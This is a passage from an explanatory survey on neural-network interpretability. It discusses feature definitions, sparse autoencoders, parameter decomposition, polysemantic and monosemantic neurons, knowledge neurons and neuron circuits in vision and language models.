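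Under the computational definition, the first neuron counts as a feature here, but "cat" and "car" do not, because the network later uses only the sum. The neuron that served earlier as an example of polysemanticity is therefore a valid unit.

It is hard to show that no part of a real network uses a property. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers remove an attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer), later components can partly compensate, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head did nothing. Williams and colleagues report an argument by Harding (2023) that one common way of deleting a property cannot distinguish it from others that happen to correlate with it, so a large effect may be due to one of those instead.

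### Seven days on a circle

All the features so far have been single directions. Engels and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, in calendar order. No single axis preserves the order of this cycle. For example, if Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is a seventh of a turn further on, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78), so the horizontal axis gives them the same value.

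Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. The circle meets this definition. A horizontal value of 0.62 leaves only two possible vertical values, so the coordinates aren't independent. Both are nonzero for most days, so they do occur together.

An SAE will tend to break the circle up anyway. With one dictionary entry per day, Tuesday needs a single coefficient of 1. With entries along the two axes, it needs coefficients of 0.62 and 0.78, which sum to 1.40. The sparsity penalty on that sum therefore favours seven separate entries, which in this idealised case also reconstruct each day perfectly. Only the angles between the entries show that the seven belong together. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping dictionary entries that point in similar directions and looking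 at each group as a whole.

The angles matter if the network calculates with them. For example, it could find the day two days after Monday by rotating Monday's point two sevenths of a full circle. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions of this kind and moved the activation from one day's place on the circle to another's. The answers changed accordingly, which is good evidence that the circle is a unit of the computation for this task. GPT-2 also has a circle of days, but it gets most of these questions wrong. We can't determine from the shape alone whether GPT-2 uses its circle for something else or not at all.

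Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, answered later in 2024 in a note called *What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?* In his view, linearity requires a network to combine features by adding their vectors and to represent a stronger feature with a longer vector, but it doesn't require features to be one-dimensional. Days of the week arranged in a circle can meet both requirements, because the vector for Tuesday can be added to the vectors for other features, and its length can vary with the feature's strength.

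This seems a fair defence of linearity, but it broadens the claim in *Toy Models* that each feature corresponds to a direction. The same paper also observes that whether a representation is linear depends on what we take the features to be. The circle is linear in the narrow sense if each of the seven days is a feature, but only in Olah's broader sense if there is one feature, "day of the week". We can't use the concept definition to choose between these, because "Tuesday" and "day of the week" are both ordinary concepts.

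### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested what SAEs find when there is nothing learned to find. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

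- the ordinary trained model;
- the same model before any training;
- a model with random weights, matched to the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- a model with the same kind of random weights, except that it kept the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and back;
- a control with trained weights, in which every token got a new random vector each time it occurred, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

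Each SAE had 64 times as many dictionary entries as the stream had dimensions, and used 32 of them per token. In the main experiments, each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens. For 100 random entries per SAE, a large language model (Llama 3.1 70B) read passages that activated the entry and described what they had in common. It then read passages with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activate the entry. A score of 1 means that it always ranked correct markings above incorrect ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

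In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues show 16 randomly chosen entries from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, with scores from 0.63 to 0.99. Five control entries from its early layers score between 0.46 and 0.57. The overlap was weaker in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

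Entries from the random networks mostly respond to particular words. One in layer 12 of the untrained model fires on "trainers", and one in a randomised model fires on "small". These are easy to describe, so they score well. A random network can produce them because a given word always enters it as the same vector. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse coefficients. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random layers with a ReLU can even make data look sparser.

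Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity spreads over different tokens, and this measurement did separate trained from random models. The spread grew with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. One entry in layer 16 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on many different numbers, mostly in European street addresses, and still scores 0.96. Only the trained model had entries that combined a wide spread with a high score.

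The paper's first version, from early 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The 2026 revision faults the metrics instead. Heap and colleagues now allow that SAEs may find more in trained networks than in random ones, and they describe the features of trained models as more complex and abstract, especially in later layers. They also concede that a random network performs a simple computation when it preserves the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe that computation faithfully.

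These concessions are reasonable, but the result is still awkward for the sparse-code definition, which has to count the "small" entry as a feature. So does the concept definition, if predicting a concept is enough. Adding a simple causal test wouldn't necessarily exclude the entry. Deleting the "small" direction from a random network would almost certainly change the output, because nearly every later weight acts on it. But the output is noise with or without the direction, and the change has nothing to do with size. The test would correctly exclude the direction only if it checked a claim about the direction's role, such as that it makes words for small things more likely.

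### Splitting the weights

An SAE uses only activations, which depend on the input text as well as the network. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead, and is the most direct attempt so far to turn the computational definition into a procedure.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all the network's weights as one long list θ and look for components P₁, P₂, …, each a list of the same length, that add up to it. Each component is a candidate mechanism, a part of the network that does one job. The loss has three terms:

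- Faithfulness is the squared difference between θ and the sum of all the components.
- Minimality applies to each input separately. The method estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output, keeps only the top few, and penalises any difference between their joint output and the original network's.
- Simplicity penalises the components in use if their weight matrices have high rank. A matrix of rank one is the simplest kind, since it reads one direction and writes one direction.

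The triangle from earlier, with three features in two dimensions, shows what the minimality term does. The network stores its input as h = Wx and reads it out as ReLU(Wᵀh), where the columns of W are the directions A, B and C, and Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. We could split W by neuron, into its two rows, or by feature, into its three columns. In both splits the pieces add up to W and each has rank one, so the splits are equal on faithfulness and simplicity. They differ on minimality. When only feature B is present, the column for B alone gives the correct readout, (0, 1, 0). The second neuron's row alone gives (0, 0.75, 0), and the first row alone is worse, so the split by neuron needs both pieces for this input. The split by feature needs only one, so it is better on minimality.

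Braun and colleagues recovered the known answer on several small networks of this sort. For the *Toy Models* network with five features in two dimensions, they found one component per feature. They also separated 100 simple functions that a network had learned to compute with 50 neurons, and identified mechanisms that spanned more than one layer. But the method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and they did not apply it to a real language model.

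Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey made the method more robust in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and train a small auxiliary network to give each piece a number g, between 0 and 1, that predicts its importance for a given input. They then multiply every piece by a random number between its g and 1, and penalise any change in the output. Another penalty pushes the g's towards zero. A piece can have g = 0 only if the network works equally well with all, some or none of it, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. This is a much stricter test than deleting one unit at a time. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), Christensen and Riggs extended the method to a small transformer and to GPT-2. They recovered the small transformer's known two-step mechanism for continuing repeated text, and found pieces of GPT-2 related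 to golf and basketball.

The method handles the unused cat direction well. The weights that write it into the layer don't affect the output, so their importance should be zero on every input. A random network should also look different from a trained one, because few of its dense random weights could be discarded on any input. The circle of days is harder because turning a point in a plane takes a matrix of rank two, so the later method would split the operation into pieces that someone has to put back together. The result still depends on the choice of inputs and on the balance between the loss terms. A component is also an operation that reads some directions and writes others, which is not quite what most people mean when they call a direction a feature.

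So far the evidence that parameter decomposition finds the right units comes almost entirely from networks whose mechanisms were known beforehand. For large models the computational definition is still mainly a standard for judging candidates that other methods supply. Applied to the cases above, the three definitions give these verdicts:

| Candidate feature | Concept definition | Sparse-code definition | Computational definition |
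|---|---|---|---|
| The "cat" direction, readable but unused | Yes if prediction is enough; no if it must affect behaviour | Yes, if cats and cars seldom occur together | No |
| The neuron that passes on the sum of "cat" and "car" | No, unless "cat or car" counts as a concept | No | Yes |
| The circle of days | Yes, as one feature or as seven | As seven directions; as one feature only if the code allows groups | Yes for day arithmetic in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B; open for GPT-2 |
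| Single-word entries in a random transformer | Yes if prediction is enough; no if it must affect related behaviour | Yes | No, except as carriers of the word's identity |

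## Evidence that neurons respond to unrelated things

To call a neuron polysemantic, we need to know which inputs activate it. Researchers can look at the inputs that excite it most, construct an input that excites it even more, or sample inputs from its whole range of activity. All three methods can miss a second, unrelated kind of input that the neuron responds to.

### Strongest examples, synthetic inputs and the full range

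The easiest method is to run the network on a large collection of images or texts, keep the 20 or so that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. If the neuron responds strongly to one thing and somewhat less strongly to five others, the top 20 may show only the first. Researchers who studied BERT called such mistakes "interpretability illusions". The shared element may also only be correlated with what the neuron detects. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve detector in InceptionV1 are of clocks, so someone who relied on them might call it a clock detector.

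Synthetic inputs are better for separating what causes a neuron to fire from what only correlates with its firing. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the method for images. It starts from random noise, then repeatedly calculates and applies small pixel changes that raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the final picture is there because it made the neuron fire more. Without constraints, the result is mostly meaningless high-frequency patterns, so researchers require the picture to keep its effect when they shift, rotate or rescale it slightly.

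However, one run produces only one extreme example. For a neuron in layer mixed4a, the optimised picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several pictures at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, supported this reading. The penalty can also add irrelevant details to a picture.

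Sampling the full range means taking inputs that excite the neuron strongly, moderately and weakly, and checking whether one description fits them all. This catches weaker second meanings, but it takes a lot of work and still misses rare ones. If 1% of a neuron's activations come from a second kind of input, a random sample of 20 activations has an 82% chance of missing that kind entirely.

### Cats, cars and curves

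The early evidence comes mostly from networks that classify photographs. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) pointed out that a unit for the class "grocery store" has to fire both for rows of produce and for a storefront. They called units that respond to several types of image multifaceted, and synthesised a separate picture for each type. Rows of produce and a storefront look very different, but both are parts of a grocery store, so few people would say that this unit has two unrelated meanings.

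The cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, unit 55 of layer mixed4e, is harder to explain by a single shared property. *Feature Visualization* reported it in 2017 as responding to a strange mixture of things. Pictures optimised to activate the neuron and to differ from one another showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues later cited such pictures as their reason for ruling out a subtle shared property. The argument is good, but it depends on a person being able to recognise the shared property if it were there.

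The weights provide separate evidence about other neurons in the same network. InceptionV1 has a fairly pure car detector in layer mixed4c, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such detector. Olah and colleagues found that it spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs. The network separates cars from other things before mixing them with dogs, which would be odd if the later neurons were detecting something that dogs and cars share.

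Unit 55 is not typical of its layer, mixed4e. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, many neurons in that layer respond to more than one concept, but the concepts usually look similar, as with a neuron for ice cream and bread. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts begin to appear one layer earlier, in mixed4d.

Curve detectors are the best-documented example of neurons that respond to a single feature. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that prefer curves at different orientations. They examined one, unit 379, across its whole range of activation. It fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata took images from every level of activation and, without seeing the levels, sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45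 degrees away from the preferred orientation. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve near that orientation.

The weak activations were less clear. If we weight each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. As evidence, they traced which neurons in the previous layer had excited unit 379 and rendered the result as pictures. These often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. This shows that curve-like signals excited the neuron, but not necessarily that the images contained curves, since neurons in the previous layer can also respond to curves that aren't there.

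Other tests support this. Simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. The neuron responded partially to angles when one side lined up with its preferred curve, so some of its weak responses to other shapes come from the same mechanism. Olah and colleagues report that when they set weights by hand to detect curves, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that any secondary function must be rare, which seems right, though they don't claim to have ruled one out.

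Even here, the individual neurons don't cover everything the layer represents. Their ten preferred orientations leave gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found SAE directions that fill them. The paper also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner directions, but it gives only examples and doesn't estimate how often this works.

CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has neurons that fall between these cases. Goh and colleagues (2021) called them multimodal neurons. One responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, much as the hippocampal unit described earlier responded to Halle Berry's face and to her name. These images look almost nothing alike but have an obvious common subject. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) lists this work among reports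 of seemingly monosemantic neurons.

### Probes that may use only a few neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for clean and mixed neurons in seven Pythia language models. The models range from 70 million parameters, with 12,288 MLP neurons in six layers, to 6.9 billion parameters, with 524,288 MLP neurons in 32 layers. They labelled text for more than 100 properties, such as its language, a word's part of speech or a named person's occupation, and trained probes to predict each property from the neurons of one layer.

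Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to at most k neurons, because the success of a probe that can use every neuron in the layer doesn't tell us much about any one of them. They first selected the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the property. They then trained a probe on these, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and retrained, repeating this as they reduced k from 256 to 1.

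If the probe still works at k = 1, one neuron is enough to pick out the property in that dataset. If it needs several neurons, the result is ambiguous, because a property such as "athlete" might be spread over polysemantic neurons, or the layer might have a separate monosemantic neuron for each sport. Checking whether the neurons fire together helps distinguish the two cases, because a footballer should activate only one of the sport neurons.

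**Compound words.** The clearest evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things came from 21 pairs of words that mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Each probe had to distinguish a pair from phrases that contained only one of its words. Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested the same neurons on much more text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

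Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest model, for example, responds to "prime factors" and to "International Coven", among many other things. Its strongest activations would not have shown this, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of text were on the fragment "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

For "social security", they found three neurons in the same layer that respond to the phrase but mostly not to either word paired with a different one. Each neuron also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. For example, suppose all three neurons have the value 2 on "social security", and each has the value 3 on various other phrases for which the other two are at 0. No threshold on one neuron isolates "social security", but the sum is 6 for that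 phrase and at most 3 for any other.

Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. One phrase and three neurons show only that the phrase is encoded across several neurons. Superposition also requires more features than neurons, and they argue that this holds because models can handle an enormous number of phrases and names. A clean sum of the three neurons' activations also doesn't prove that later layers use that sum.

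Mixed neurons can still be better units than arbitrary directions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 neurons that best predicted each compound word with the 50 best axes of a random basis, and the neurons predicted the words better. Similarly, *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in image models often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

The same study found neurons that each seem to respond to only one thing. One fires on French text, and another fires on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting such a neuron to zero made the model worse at predicting that kind of text and barely affected other text. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2%, so a neuron can reliably indicate French even when the model depends little on it.

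These neurons do not match human categories exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons do not fire on comments. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove. A proof would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

A neuron can score well as a detector of one feature even when most of its activations are on something else. Gurnee and colleagues scored probes by F1, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) and recall R (the share of true cases that the probe detects) as 2PR/(P + R). One neuron scored above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers. However, the negative examples were random tokens, so they included few from rare kinds of text. Paper titles made up less than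 half of all the neuron's activations. The rest were on section titles, so "title" is a better description, but the score would have been just as high if they had been on unrelated text, such as recipes.

The neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases were in early layers, while those that tracked a language or type of document were mostly in middle layers. The weights fit this pattern, since neurons in the first quarter of the layers tend to have both large input weights and strongly negative biases, as one would expect if they detected specific phrases in superposition. InceptionV1 seems to show the opposite trend, with neurons that respond to unrelated things appearing only in its later layers. The studies used different methods and the networks perform different tasks, so there is little reason to expect a general rule about depth.

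Larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but not for every property. Some properties got a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Others may have split, with one neuron for words in all capitals replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

### Mixed neurons in a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* studied a much smaller network, with one layer of 512 MLP neurons. Besides the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, Bricken and colleagues describe one that responds to base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits), code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Another responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

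They also searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script. Only one neuron had any, in a single example, and 18 of its other examples were in English. An SAE trained on the same layer did find a direction for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active. Looking only at the neurons' top examples might therefore lead us to underestimate how much the layer represents Arabic.

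To compare typical neurons with SAE directions, one of the researchers rated a sample of both without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from 11 bands between zero and the maximum activation, and scored how well one explanation fitted the examples and the unit's effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0, which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median score for bands of SAE directions was 12, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Automated explanation scores also favoured the SAE directions. This is strong evidence that most neurons in this model are hard to interpret, but weaker evidence that they are polysemantic, because a neuron with one unfamiliar meaning could also score 0.

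### How common is mixing?

Newer papers also report mixed neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, another to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers, and a third to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues call polysemanticity widespread in large language models. Their method groups a neuron's activations by meaning and describes each group separately.

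There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of neurons that are polysemantic in a current large model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a finding by Geva and colleagues (2020) that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. That figure and the ratings from the 512-neuron model still hold for the networks they describe, but we can't use either to infer the share in a model thousands of times larger. The several patterns that a neuron fires on may also be related to each other.

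More recent figures depend heavily on how researchers define "polysemantic". *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. When GPT-2 was tested on two classes of film reviews, the classes' top neurons overlapped by more than 60%, compared with 30% expected by chance. But this doesn't show that those neurons mix unrelated things, because both classes consist of film reviews, and neurons that respond to films, or that are active on almost any text, would be in both sets.

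*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies another way to overcount polysemantic neurons. The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. A neuron that responds to the word will fire in both contexts, and a measure that compares meanings will flag it as polysemantic. On a dataset built around such words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated flagged neurons shared a word form and did not reflect a different concept. The share in ordinary text could be much lower, since the dataset concentrates on ambiguous words. Still, some of what researchers have counted as polysemanticity is probably just a response to spelling.

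### Who decides what is unrelated?

InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways over three layers, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. It also has neurons that respond to both dogs and cars. Both types of neuron receive signals for two different things and fire for either. People call the first type a dog-head detector and the second type polysemantic because they already have a concept that covers both kinds of dog head.

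Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron multifaceted if the things it responds to are related in meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if they are unrelated, such as dice and poetry. They admit that this distinction is currently subjective. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) replaces the judgement with a numerical measure for vision models. It represents a neuron's example images as vectors that encode their meaning, divides them into groups, and measures how much the groups' vectors differ in direction. This makes the comparison repeatable, but the result depends on which images the system that produces the vectors encodes as similar, and the researchers still used a study with human participants to choose between versions of the measure.

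There is good evidence that many neurons in both vision and language models respond to several things that people would describe separately. It is much less clear how often those things are unrelated in a way that affects the network's computation. The neuron for languages other than English could be responding to a jumble of languages or detecting "not English". We can't tell which from the texts that activate it alone. We would also need to know whether later layers process those languages alike.

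## Language-model neurons with an identifiable function

The texts that activate a neuron show only what it responds to. Researchers learn how it affects the output by changing its value and running the rest of the network. In language models, they have found some single neurons, and many small groups of neurons, whose contribution to a prediction is fairly clear.

### Sentiment, number and confidence

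In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford and colleagues trained a language model on Amazon product reviews and found an early example, a single "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The model's representations improved on earlier results for film and product reviews but had no noticeable advantage on two other kinds of text classification, so what the model had learned probably reflected its training text.

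Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and carries a state forward, tracks grammatical number. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb has to agree with "athlete", although "managers" is closer. Two units were largely responsible for tracking number over long distances, and they were partly controlled by other units that tracked sentence structure. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes one of these structure-tracking units as following the link between the main subject and its verb across various constructions.

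Such units could be accidents of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* using five GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, they correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four and took the best match in each. From these correlations they subtracted the best ones obtained with random mixtures of neurons, and they counted a neuron as universal if more than 0.5 remained. By this measure, 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2% in GPT-2 small were universal.

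Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation. One fires if the previous token contains a comma, and another lowers the probability of numbers that could be years between 1700 and 2050. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them made predictions significantly worse. However, the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and copies with the same architecture and training data are the most favourable case for finding universal neurons. The other neurons may still be useful despite the low percentages, since each copy might spread the same features over its neurons differently.

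Some neurons have a function but no recognisable topic. "Entropy neurons", in the last layer, change how confident the model is while barely favouring any particular token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how they do this in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Before a transformer makes its prediction, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the entries of the residual stream and divides them by their standard deviation. The unembedding, a table of weights, then turns the result into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores to probabilities. Entropy neurons have large outgoing weights, but they write almost entirely along directions to which the unembedding gives almost no weight. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.

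Suppose the part of the residual stream that the unembedding reads has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length is now 20, so LayerNorm divides by twice as much and every score is halved. If three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 51%, 31% and 19%. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities are more even.

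To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average values, once with LayerNorm working normally and once with its divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. They found entropy neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. On repeated text, where a model can become very confident about the next token, these neurons lower that confidence, which limits the model's error when the repetition stops. The usual shortcut for estimating what a last-layer neuron does, multiplying its outgoing weights by the unembedding, would miss these effects.

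### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) claimed that a handful of neurons express a particular fact. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is" with the answer blank. For each neuron, they raised its value from zero to its actual level in 20 steps and used gradients to estimate how much this added to the probability of the right answer. They then kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but they had adjusted the threshold for keeping a neuron to get between two and five, so the small number partly reflects that choice.

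Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling the activations raised it by 31%. The same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost none of their neurons.

A 29% fall is still modest, since an answer with a probability of 0.60 drops to 0.43 and may well remain the model's first choice. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same procedure to grammar and found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "both" and "several", as expected if the neuron represents plural number. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes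 before plural nouns but doesn't require one ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Zeroing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural.

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a related method that edits MLP weights. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of token use, not knowledge. This is a good argument against the word "knowledge", but the plural neuron still has a small, real effect on the output.

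Many other studies did not change any neurons. They trained probes to predict a property and ranked neurons by how much they helped the probe. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) showed that this is risky because the neurons most useful to a probe only partly overlap with those the model uses. Using coordinates of the word vectors in multilingual BERT, it compared two rankings based on probes with a simpler one based on differences between averages. The simpler ranking was not the best for prediction, but it was better at picking coordinates that the model used, in the sense that changing them changed the model's predictions. The French neuron in the largest Pythia model shows the same gap between being useful to a probe and being used by the model.

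### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who trace circuits have mostly used SAE directions or similar learned units because they assumed that a circuit of neurons would be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Each example pairs singular and plural versions of the start of a sentence, such as "The parent" and "The parents". The aim is to explain the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is".

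To rank neurons, they estimate how much each contributes to this difference. A simple estimate multiplies the change in the neuron's value between the two versions by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score difference changes with the neuron's value. But this is only accurate for small changes. Llama's activation function, for example, is SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 2 its output is 1.76 and its slope is 1.09, so multiplying value by slope gives 2.18, which overestimates the output. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope over many steps, which is slow and can be noisy in deep networks.

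Arora and colleagues use RelP instead, which holds σ(x) constant at its value for the current input. At x = 2 that constant is 0.88, and 2 × 0.88 gives exactly 1.76. RelP also fixes the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation steps. Where the network multiplies two quantities together, RelP halves the gradient, because otherwise each would get credit for the whole product. One backward pass is then enough. These simplifications only affect which neurons the researchers pick, and the tests that follow use the original network.

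A good circuit should pass two tests: the score difference should survive when all units outside the circuit are set to their average values, and disappear when only the circuit's units are. Earlier comparisons had used the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, and switching to the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits with integrated gradients, but about the same size with RelP. Of the model's more than 450,000 neurons, about 100 were enough to control verb agreement, and about 200 gave near-perfect results on both tests. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error that SAEs introduce.

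This is strong evidence that neurons should be a standard baseline. But the sentences came from four simple templates, and a list of neurons does not explain how they work together. Recovering just over 80% of the behaviour took roughly 100,000 connections among the 1,000 top-ranked neurons.

In their second test, the model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They traced 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier researchers had found the same categories in a different model, using learned units. Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group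 except "state", and suppressing "Texas" produced the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

The steering results are convincing for "Texas" and "say a capital", but the group names describe only the neurons' roles in this question. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words ending in "un". Someone chose the 23 neurons by reading the descriptions, and the other 234 are left out of the explanation.

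### Adding six months to August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a mechanism that Llama-3.1-8B reuses across quite different questions. Asked what month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition with features that repeat at intervals of 2, 5 and 10, and none that repeat at intervals of 12. For example, a feature with period 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and one with period 10 tracks the last digit.

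This complicates the earlier evidence about days on a circle. Llama-3.1-8B also represents months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues find that the model does not add by moving around that circle. Intervening on a circular representation could still change the answer, because the circle may supply the starting month or day for an addition that happens elsewhere.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* that the mechanism includes 28 neurons in layer 18. The neurons work on plain sums as well as on hours, weekdays and months. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate them might therefore see several unrelated subjects and miss that the network performs the same operation on all of them.

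### Neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly work together, whatever the task, rather than starting from chosen tasks as the work on verb agreement, state capitals and arithmetic did. They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log probability of the model's top prediction. They then recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

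Shilov and colleagues then built a graph in which two neurons are connected if they appear on these lists together much more often than chance predicts. Two neurons that are each listed for 1% of prompts would appear together on about 1,000 of the ten million prompts by chance. An algorithm divided the graph into tightly connected groups, called communities, at six levels of granularity. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts.

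Neurons can appear together without doing anything useful together, so each community had to pass three tests on new prompts. The tests use the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones and is zero if they don't move at all. If the model was certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means about 82%. Within a chosen set of layers,

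- zeroing the community must cause a divergence of at least 0.7, so it is necessary;
- zeroing all the other MLP neurons except the always-on ones must cause at most 0.2, so it is sufficient;
- zeroing everything except the always-on neurons must cause at least 0.7, which rules out layers that don't matter for the prompt.

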